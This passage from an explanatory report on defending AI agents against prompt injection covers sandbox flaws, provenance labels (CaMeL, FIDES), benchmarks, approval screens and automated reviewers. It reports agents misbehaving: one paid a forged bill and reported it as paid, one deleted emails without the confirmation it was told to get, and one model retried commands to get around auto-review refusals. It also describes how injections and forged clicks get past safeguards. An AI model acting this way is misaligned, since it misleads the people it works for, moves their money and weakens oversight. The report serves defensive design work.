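The second flaw was in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. Its sandbox was supposed to let the agent write only inside the folder where the user had started work. NIST's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, published in September 2025, explains that the software could instead base the boundary on a folder name generated by the model. The agent could then write files and run commands wherever the program had permission. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Version 0.39.0 fixed it by basing the boundary on the folder the user had chosen.

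This monitor was not tamperproof, because the model could influence the limit meant to contain it. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it let the assistant supply the payment cap as a parameter or decide which suppliers counted as registered.

The Codex flaw did not affect a separate restriction that blocked network access. A second, independent limit can therefore contain some of the damage when the first fails. The company could enforce the purchasing assistant's daily cap both in its own payment service and at the bank, so the €40,000 maximum would hold unless both failed.

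### The cost in usefulness

Every limit also blocks some legitimate work. The purchasing assistant can't pay a new supplier until an employee has registered the account, and an urgent invoice for €6,000 has to wait for someone to approve it. Willison quotes OpenAI's head of security as saying that Lockdown Mode was not meant for everyone and involved some loss of functionality. OpenAI's guide warns that controls which make ordinary work difficult can push employees towards tools with less oversight.

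Limiting permissions has the fewest drawbacks for an agent with one predictable job. O'Reilly contrasts such an agent with a general coding agent that may summarise a file, write a program, run it and query company data in a single session. Permissions broad enough for all four tasks would be too broad for any one of them. The article recommends granting access for one action at a time and withdrawing it immediately afterwards, which takes more work to build but avoids leaving the agent with powers it seldom needs.

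The purchasing company can adjust its caps to suit its payments. Suppose it normally pays less than €20,000 a day but owes €60,000 on the last day of each month. A permanent cap of €60,000 would avoid the delay but raise the maximum loss over two days from €40,000 to €120,000. If an employee instead raised the cap only for the last day of the month, the maximum would be €80,000 for a takeover that included that day and €40,000 at other times.

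## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the action

Caps and permissions limit how much damage a deceived assistant can do, but the attacker still chooses which of the permitted actions it takes. Several designs prevent this by letting only the operator or the user choose the action. Text from an invoice, for example, can still supply a value such as the amount.

### The two-model design

Willison proposed the simplest of these designs in 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools but never reads untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The orchestrator, which is ordinary software, stores untrusted text under a name such as $EMAIL and shows the privileged model only the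 name.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the purchasing manager a summary of a supplier's latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the orchestrator stores it as $EMAIL. The privileged model then has the quarantined model summarise $EMAIL, and the orchestrator stores the result as $SUMMARY. The privileged model calls the email tool with the manager's address and $SUMMARY, which the orchestrator replaces with the summary text just before sending. An injection in the supplier's email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send or pay anything.

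The injection can still corrupt the summary. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn that a quarantined model drafting a reply could hide confidential data in invisible characters, or include further injections aimed at the user's colleagues. The risk is greater when the quarantined model extracts an email address or account number. The privileged model uses that value without seeing it, so the attacker can choose who receives the message or money.

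### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, addresses this problem by recording where each value came from and checking the record before the agent uses the value. It works in four steps:

1. A planning model writes a short program from the user's request alone, before any model has read untrusted content.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a provenance label to every value. The label records the value's source and who may read it.
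3. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the call's parameters against a policy, and refuses the call if they break it.

An employee might ask the purchasing assistant to pay the latest supplier invoice. The planning model could write this program:

```
email  = read_latest_supplier_email()
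fields = extract(email, order_number, amount, account)
pay(fields.order_number, fields.amount, fields.account)
```

Suppose the invoice contains a hidden request to email the company's order records to a stranger. The request never reaches the planning model, and the program has no step that sends email. The request may still influence the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong order number, amount or account.

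Now suppose the attacker changes only the account number and writes no instruction. The quarantined model correctly extracts the attacker's number, and the program calls the payment tool as planned. Fixing the program in advance therefore does not stop this fraud. The policy has to stop it, for example by requiring account numbers to come from the employee or the company's register of suppliers. This number is labelled as coming from an outside email, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

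The same policy would also refuse every genuine invoice, because the program takes all its account numbers from invoices. The program therefore has to use the narrower payment tool described earlier, which accepts only an order number.

Ma and colleagues describe a case where this kind of fraud got past a filter. A user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The forged bill listed the attacker's account under "Remittance Details" and included a notice that the payment destination had changed. None of its sentences read as an explicit instruction, so the PIGuard filter let the whole bill through. The agent paid the attacker and reported that the bill was paid. When they tested CaMeL on the same set of banking tasks, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

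### How labels spread in FIDES

CaMeL's labels rely on information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies it more flexibly. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it.

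When software combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result z receives a label at least as restrictive as either of theirs. The symbol ⊔, called a join, stands for this combination:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

For integrity, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. For confidentiality, only people who could read both originals may read the result. Suppose the staff and the supplier Acme may read Acme's prices, while the staff and the supplier Birch may read Birch's:

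{staff, Acme} ⊔ {staff, Birch} = {staff, Acme} ∩ {staff, Birch} = {staff}

Only staff may therefore read a comparison of the two price lists. If an injection leads the assistant to email it to Acme, the software can block the email because Acme is not on the list of readers.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. The first allows a consequential tool call, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to the call and supplied its parameters. The second allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy limits what a message can reveal, although an injection can still cause the agent to send one. A company can also set rules for individual parameters, for example by requiring an email's recipient, but not its text, to come from trusted data.

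If the planning model reads everything, opening one invoice makes its whole context window count as untrusted, and the first policy then blocks all further payments. FIDES avoids this by hiding data only when showing it would make the context window's label more restrictive. It stores the hidden data in a variable, as in the two-model design. FIDES can also label each field of a tool's result separately, so the planning model might see an order's date but not a supplier's comment on the order.

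The planning model can also read a variable's contents, and its context window then takes on that data's label. An assistant could read a supplier's complaint this way and explain it to an employee, but it could no longer make payments in the same context window without approval.

### Letting short answers through

FIDES lets the planning model get limited information from untrusted text while the text stays hidden from it. The planning model can send a quarantined model a question about a hidden variable and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The software enforces the restriction as the quarantined model generates the answer, so no injection can turn it into a paragraph of instructions.

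The label then records the type of answer as well as its source. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy can allow a consequential action to use untrusted answers of a restricted type but not untrusted free text.

This would solve the purchasing assistant's remaining problem, that the order number has to come from the invoice. If the company has 40 open orders, the quarantined model could be limited to choosing one of them, a choice that carries about 5.3 bits of information. With the narrower payment tool, the most an attacker could do is get the wrong open order paid. The money would still go to a genuine supplier, in the amount the company had agreed.

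However, limiting the information does not always limit the harm. In the earlier travel refund example, the agent must decide whether the department head approved the payment. If the answer comes from an email an attacker wrote, one false "yes" is enough to release the money. A company should accept short answers only where it could tolerate the worst of the permitted options.

### Six design patterns

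Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six patterns for building agents. Their principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They don't expect general-purpose agents built on current language models to offer reliable security guarantees, so each pattern limits the tasks an agent can do to make it more secure.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it suits | What an attacker can still do |
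|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may not see the results of its actions, and may choose only from a fixed list | Directing customers to an order page or a settings page | Very little through tool results, since the model never reads them |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results may not add or change steps | Email and calendar work with predictable steps | Change the content of a planned message or payment |
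| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use harmful tools or influence how another document is handled | Sorting many separate files, such as invoices or CVs | Have its own document sorted wrongly |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read untrusted text | Work that passes text from one tool to another | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text may not change the program | Tasks with several steps that a program can express | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
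| Context minimisation | The user's message may not remain in the context window when the model writes its answer | Customer service, where the user may be the attacker | Influence the first step, before the software removes the message |

CaMeL is an example of code, then execute, with labels and policies added.

The map-reduce pattern could help with the purchasing company's incoming mail. A quarantined model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. Ordinary software collects the files marked as invoices, and another model emails them to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the first model to mark it as an invoice, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could achieve the same by sending something that looks like an invoice.

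A fixed plan can still allow harmful actions when its tools are broad. Another of their examples is an assistant that organises files on a computer and commits in advance to using two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could make the assistant find confidential files and move them to a public network drive. A company that uses this pattern should fix the permitted folders in the plan as well as the commands.

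### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence on these designs comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated office tools used in many of the tests described earlier. It has 97 user tasks in four settings: banking, Slack, travel and general office work. Each setting has a list of attacker's goals. AgentDojo combines user tasks with these goals into 629 attack cases, and checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

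According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. For an assistant that pays invoices, nearly tripling the cost of running the model probably adds little compared with the loss from a single misdirected payment.

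Ma and colleagues found a much larger loss of usefulness when they ran CaMeL, with its designers' own software and policies, on five other models in every setting except office work. CaMeL allowed between 0% and 1.8% of attacks, but agents completed only 26% to 53% of tasks, compared with 63% to 90% without a defence. These models may have been worse at writing complete programs in advance than OpenAI's o3, the reasoning model the designers had used.

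The loss also depended on the kind of task. GPT-5.4-mini completed 70% of the travel tasks with or without CaMeL, but CaMeL reduced its score on the Slack tasks from 95% to 43%. A company considering such a design should test it on its own work, with its own model, rather than rely on the average.

FIDES also stopped every AgentDojo attack in its designers' tests when they enforced suitable policies. When they turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded even though FIDES still hid untrusted text. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simple agent under the same kind of enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. These results come mostly from fixed attacks, since researchers have done little adaptive testing of such designs.

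Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, several of whom also worked on FIDES, argue that the usual comparison is unfair to these designs. It compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that acts freely, although companies often require a person to approve each consequential action by an undefended agent. They therefore counted the tasks that agents running on o3-mini could complete without needing any approval:

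| Agent | Tasks completed without approval (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval required for every consequential action | 24.3 |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | 59.1 |

Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies, so that it can look for a way to complete the task within them. If a company would otherwise check every payment by hand, labels can let an agent do more work on its own.

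### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

All of these designs have trouble when the agent cannot know its next step until it has read something. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data turns out to be. If S(d) is the set of sequences that complete the task when the data is d, the condition is that the sets for all possible data have at least one sequence in common:

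⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible data d

A sequence of steps may refer by name to values that are not yet known. Forwarding the latest invoice to the accounts department meets the condition, because the steps are the same for any invoice. Carrying out whatever a support ticket asks for does not meet it, because the steps depend on what the ticket says.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan along the way. It also reports that AgentDojo's data rarely contains useful instructions, so a defence can score well by ignoring every instruction it finds. Real websites often contain instructions that the agent needs, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first.

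Li and colleagues' benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and involves about three applications. AgentDyn also puts the attacks in more realistic places. An injection in AgentDojo may appear in the main text of a harmless person's website, while an attacker on a similar page in AgentDyn controls only the advertising banner.

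The table shows results for GPT-4o with several defences, in per cent. Meta SecAlign is a separate model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. Before the agent starts, Tool Filter selects the tools a task seems to need and disables the others.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 27.6 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0 | 9.0 |
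| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the four models tested, because its program could not include steps the agent would discover only later. Its perfect security score means little here, since an agent that completes no tasks is also hard to misuse. Progent had to manage more tools than in AgentDojo and gradually blocked most of the ones the agent needed.

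CaMeL may still be useful in practice despite these results. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need a changing plan, so CaMeL was almost bound to fail them. They also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out the usual way of handling an unexpected step. Three of the researchers had helped design DRIFT, which did better than the other designs that restrict an agent's actions. The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are fairly weak against the newest models, so Meta SecAlign's 9.0% is more likely to understate than overstate the risk from a determined attacker.

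The benchmark shows that a company has to know what kind of work it is giving the agent. A fixed program suits paying invoices against existing orders but not resolving suppliers' complaints, because each complaint may require different steps. AutoDojo's results showed that attacks also succeed most often on such open-ended requests.

Prudentia handles some open-ended tasks by letting the user endorse untrusted data, which the software then relabels as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where each item needs a consequential tool call. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But endorsement gives the whole email power over the agent's actions, so a user who has read only the visible list would also be endorsing any instruction hidden in it. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem for these designs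 is working out which open-ended tasks can be secured.

### Side channels, wrong labels and false facts

Labels follow data that software copies or combines, but information can also leak through the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent opens a supplier's web page only if the company's bank balance is above €100,000. The supplier can see whether anyone opened the page, and so learns something about the balance even though the agent never sent the figure. Security engineers call such a leak a side channel.

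CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working side-channel attacks on their own system, one of which relied on an error that the attacker could trigger. Costa and colleagues' proven guarantee for FIDES also covers only direct flows of data. They considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything outsiders can observe after it has read confidential data. The purchasing assistant, for example, could not email a supplier after looking up an order.

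The labels also have to be right when data enters the system. If an employee pastes a supplier's message into a request, the software treats any injected text in it as the employee's own. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. A company database may also include comments that suppliers typed into a form. If the lookup tool labels everything from the database as trusted, an injection in one of those comments can influence payments.

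Fine-grained labels work well when the boundary between sources is clear. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. They labelled users' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and menus as trusted. Attacks hijacked an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site, but never hijacked Prudentia. The tasks were easy to protect because the agent only had to comment or vote on a post and didn't need to read it. An email has no such clear boundary between a supplier's honest sentences and an attacker's.

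Correctly labelled data can still be false. A supplier might bill for 500 parts after delivering 400, without including any instruction to the agent. If the policy lets the amount come from the invoice, the company will overpay. Checking the amount against the order and the delivery record would catch the overcharge, but only if those records are accurate. A false statement can also cause harm when an employee acts on a summary that contains it, a risk explicitly outside CaMeL's scope.

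Finally, someone has to write the policies. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn because each AgentDyn setting would have needed extensive policies. A policy that accepts account numbers from any internal mailbox would accept a fraudster's number as soon as an employee forwarded the false invoice. Adopting these designs also takes more work than adding a check in front of the tools. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a company has to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL or adopt a new planner to use FIDES, while Progent can run alongside an existing agent. But Progent checks only the tool call and its parameters, so it cannot check whether an account number came from the supplier register or from the invoice.

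## Approval before an action and reversal after it

Caps and provenance labels may not stop a supplier from billing for more parts than it delivered. To catch such cases, the company needs the purchasing assistant's actions to be reviewable. An action is reviewable if someone can check it accurately before it takes effect, or can detect it afterwards in time to reverse it.

Checking an action beforehand usually means showing a reviewer an approval prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. The prompt is useful only if it shows the action's real parameters and the reviewer has the time and knowledge to refuse.

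### What the reviewer has to see

*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a user who asks a browser agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft" but sends 5,000 to a stranger. If the confirmation prompt repeats the label, it matches the user's request, so the user approves it and the money is sent. If the prompt instead shows the payee and amount that the page will submit, the user refuses.

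Kodathala and colleagues consider an approval meaningful only if an attacker who controls the agent cannot produce it, and if it applies to exactly the action that the software then carries out. Similarly, European payment rules already require the code that a customer enters to confirm an online payment to be tied to the payee and amount on the screen, and to become invalid if either changes.

For the purchasing assistant, an approval that meets both conditions could work as follows:

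1. The assistant proposes a payment, and software outside its control stores the exact tool call.
2. That software writes the approval request from the stored call and the company's records, showing the supplier, account, amount and order. Any explanation by the assistant appears separately, marked as untrusted.
3. An employee approves the request through a channel that the assistant cannot use. The approval expires after a set time and works only once.
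4. The payment service carries out the stored call, so the assistant cannot substitute another.

Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software frameworks for running agents. They were able to test eight for whether an action could still be changed after approval, and four had this flaw.

They also tested step 2 with a simulated approver that compared each request with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description and 3% when trusted software did. With 15 language models as approvers, trusted descriptions raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. No people took part, so the figures show how much evidence a good display provides, but not how carefully an employee would read it.

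An approval request can list accurate parameters and still omit what the approver needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reconciles invoices and may send an auditor only the summary totals. An injected note leads it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and the request does not show what the file contains.

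Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that tracks which data went into each file and shows the combined result, for example that an attachment came from raw invoice rows. They compared it with three simpler screens in a study of 80 volunteers, each of whom used one screen to make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time per decision (seconds) |
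|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined result stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Reviewers with more information clearly made better decisions. The benefit of stating the combined result is less certain, because the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Their conditions were also unusually favourable, since half the requests were unsafe and they had only 12 to consider. An employee who sees one fraudulent payment a month has much less reason to stay alert.

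Carefully reviewing 200 approvals a day at 33.2 seconds each would also take an employee 1 hour and 51 minutes, and the employee would need the delivery records to notice an overcharge.

### How well people review in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to prompt users for approval by default before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

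Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that people get used to approving. A review step that caught 13.6% of fraudulent payments would reduce the purchasing company's losses by only about a seventh.

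Anthropic published the study to support replacing these prompts with automated review, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The figure may therefore be too low for an employee responsible for the company's money. Users do examine some requests more closely, and they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, although many of the rejected plans may be unhelpful rather than dangerous.

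Frequent prompts also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the software was approving actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt may show a command that runs a script without showing what the script does.

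People do no better when an agent actively misleads them. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people carried out realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed anything wrong, and technical experts were often easier to deceive than other participants. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the task and were easy to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with AI agents, reports that reviewers may not realise their attention has slipped. Employers therefore cannot count on employees to report that they have stopped checking.

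Asking the user for approval can help the attacker. *Invisible Ink Threats* (2026) tested agents that could ask a simulated novice user about suspicious steps. Attack success rose by 7.8% on average, and for GPT-5.1 on one site it doubled, from 21.2% to 42.4%. The injected goals were minor and looked like normal parts of the task, so the user had no evidence to justify refusing, and approval made the agent more likely to continue. The simulation was checked with only three real people, who agreed to between 69% and 77% of the requests.

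Fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants decided on each action individually. Others first wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about actions such as spending money. The rule writers saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but the share of unrequested actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had mostly chosen "ask", and of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when prompted. Eighteen prompts may be too few to produce the fatigue that Anthropic measured.

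Reviewers did much better in *VerificAgent* (2025), which tested an agent that saves instructions for later use. Of 60 malicious entries, 13 got past two automated checks, and human reviewers removed all 13. The test was small, but these reviewers were checking a file as a separate job, not answering prompts in the middle of other work.

The purchasing company could similarly have an employee check a list of large or unusual payments against the orders and delivery records once a day. O'Reilly's procurement example also requires human approval for invoices above $10,000. Such a threshold, like a payment cap, has to count related payments together.

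The company should also limit how many approval requests the assistant can make. When Kodathala and colleagues flooded a simulated human approver with requests, between 45% and 60% of attacks succeeded, even with trusted descriptions and each approval limited to one action. They recommend capping pending requests, merging duplicates, and imposing a lockout after repeated refusals.

### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

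An approval also has to come from the person it is attributed to. In July 2026, the security company Manifold published a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model act on websites where the user is logged in. The extension starts certain ready-made tasks when the user clicks a button on claude.ai. According to The Hacker News (2026), it did not check the browser's record of whether a person or a program had made the click, so another extension could forge the click.

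The attack worked only if the user had installed a second extension that could run code on claude.ai, and a forged click could start only nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, calendar, or latest Google document and its comments. In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. The task ran silently only if the user had chosen to let Claude act without asking. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 when Claude could act without asking.

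An extension could quietly hijack Claude only if it had access to claude.ai and the user had turned approval off. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, overstates this by writing that any extension a user installs could do so. If approval was on, the forged click started a task without the user's decision, but the user still had to approve it. A user in the habit of clicking "approve" might let the task run anyway.

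Manifold reported the flaw to Anthropic on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier one. The Hacker News inspected the version released on 7 July and found that the extension still accepted forged clicks. Anthropic had not released a patch as of 14 July, although Manifold said one line of code rejecting program-generated clicks would fix the flaw. Hexnode (2026), a software vendor, noted two days later that public reports had not identified any real attacks.

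Manifold also found that a setting in the extension's own web address could turn off all approvals. Outsiders could not directly change that address, but another bug might let them. The purchasing company should keep such a setting where neither the assistant nor a web page can alter it.

### Instructing the model to ask first

A developer can also tell the model itself when to stop and ask for approval, but the model may not comply. Yan describes an agent that began deleting emails from a safety researcher's inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

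OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. It tested its models with and without the policy in simulated workplaces. The table shows how often the models caused unintended outcomes, in per cent.

| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0 | 7.4 |
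| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unintended outcomes | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, all unintended outcomes | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The policy reduced unauthorised transactions by about four fifths for GPT-5.6 Sol and by more than a third for GPT-6 Astra, which made far fewer to begin with. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

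These tests used ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but no prompt injections, so they measured how well a model avoids mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive it. The results do not show whether Astra would still ask for approval if an attacker wrote in an invoice that the user had already approved the payment. If the payment service refuses every large payment that lacks a valid approval, the safeguard does not depend on the model asking for one.

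### Automated review

Because people approve so many actions without checking them, Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a second model that reviews what their coding agents do. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscriptions in August 2026. In October it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system for approving an agent's actions before they run. Fixed rules allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. A classifier based on a language model reviews everything else in two stages. The first stage makes a quick decision and errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action in more detail and makes the final decision. When the classifier blocks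 an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, it has to ask the user.

The second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the complete system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. Auto mode did better in the experiment with paid testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands.

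OpenAI's auto-review checks actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four, and the user had to step in for the other three.

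In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also refused 99.3% of actions caused by injections in three serious categories, such as password theft. The second figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included other categories, such as deleting or altering data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious.

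The two systems differ in what the reviewer can read. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents the agent has read, so injected text in an invoice cannot reach the classifier directly. But the classifier often cannot determine where a detail came from. If a user asked the agent to pay the day's invoices and the agent then submitted a payment to an unfamiliar account, the classifier could not determine whether the account number came from the company's register or from an attacker.

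According to OpenAI's user guide *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees relevant tool outputs. It can therefore compare a payment with the invoice, but it also reads anything an attacker wrote in the invoice.

Both systems are still model-level defences, since a model makes the decision. OpenAI warns that auto-review does not guarantee security, and its testers found ways to mislead auto-review into approving actions. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around auto-review's refusals in 5% of runs, mostly by issuing a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. To limit such retries, Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row.

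Automated review suits actions that fixed rules cannot easily judge, such as running a new program, and it can catch many mistakes that a tired person would approve. It does not replace the fixed rules for payments, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Matching each action to a safeguard

The company can reduce its dependence on any reviewer by making more actions reversible. An action is reversible if the company can fully restore the earlier state. It is compensable if a later action can make up for most of the harm, as when a supplier refunds an overpayment. It is irreversible if neither is possible. The purchasing assistant's actions could be sorted like this:

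| Action | How far the company can undo it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Marking an invoice as matched to an order | Reversible | Allow it, and keep the earlier record |
| Scheduling a payment to a registered supplier | Reversible until the bank sends the money | Delay the payment, with approval above €5,000 |
| A completed payment to a registered supplier | Compensable in most cases | Ask for a refund or deduct the sum from later invoices |
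| A routine notice to a supplier | Irreversible, though a correction may help | Use fixed wording |
| Any other email to a supplier | Irreversible | Save a draft for an employee to send |
| A payment to an unregistered account | Usually irreversible | Give the assistant no means of making it |

Registering a new supplier is easy to undo in the records, but it allows payments that may be hard to reverse. An employee should therefore register the supplier, after confirming the account through contact details that did not come from the invoice.

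Delay is particularly useful for invoices because most are not due immediately. A delay works only if someone discovers the problem and cancels the payment before it ends. Suppose the assistant can schedule at most C of payments a day, the company takes D days to discover a takeover and cancel what remains, and the payment service holds each payment for H days. The most that can leave the account is then approximately:

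maximum loss = C × max(0, D − H)

With the earlier cap of €20,000 a day and two days to discovery, a one-day hold would halve the maximum loss from €40,000 to €20,000, and a three-day hold would reduce it to zero. If discovery took a week, the maximum loss with a three-day hold would be €80,000.

These figures depend on someone checking the list of scheduled payments, because a payment on hold does not yet appear on a bank statement. The employee should get the list directly from the payment service, since a hijacked assistant may report that everything is in order, as the agent in Ma and colleagues' test did after paying a forged bill. The assistant must also be unable to shorten the hold or mark a payment as urgent.

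### Undo and transactions

Databases provide a form of undo called a transaction, which groups several changes and then applies either all of them or none. An agent can work in a similar way on a copy of the data. The purchasing assistant could update a copy of the supplier records overnight, and an employee could review the differences in the morning and accept or discard them. The real records would stay unchanged until then.

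Coding agents already have something similar in version control, which stores earlier versions of a project's files. Anthropic's auto mode allows edits inside the project folder without calling the classifier, partly because developers can review them through version control. Version control does not protect work that the developer has not yet saved as a version, so auto mode also checks for unsaved work before commands that could discard it.

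A transaction can undo only changes that the software controls. It cannot recall an email or take money back from another company's account. For tasks with outside effects, engineers can pair each step with a compensating step and have the software run these in reverse order if something goes wrong. For example, the assistant might reserve money in the budget, schedule a payment and then notify the supplier. To undo this, the software would send a correction, cancel the payment and release the money. The notice is the only step that the company cannot fully reverse, so it should come last, after every check has passed.

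Attackers can also target the means of recovery. One of the malicious entries that got past the automated checks in *VerificAgent* was an instruction never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files. A company should therefore store its backups and earlier records where the agent cannot change them. The power to undo actions also needs protection, because an agent that can cancel any scheduled payment could be manipulated into cancelling genuine ones.

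The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cared whether they could undo an agent's action and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. For example, an employee who finds one false payment in the queue needs to know which invoice caused it and which other payments that invoice affected before deciding what to cancel.

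## Tracing each action to a person, an instruction and a source

An employee who finds a false payment can trace its cause only if the assistant's actions are attributable. An action is attributable if records tie it to the person who authorised it, the agent that took it and the content that influenced it. An investigator needs to find out:

- who authorised the task, and what exactly they asked for
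- which agent acted, with which version of the model and its standing instructions
- which credentials the agent used, and what those credentials allowed
- which content the agent had read before it acted

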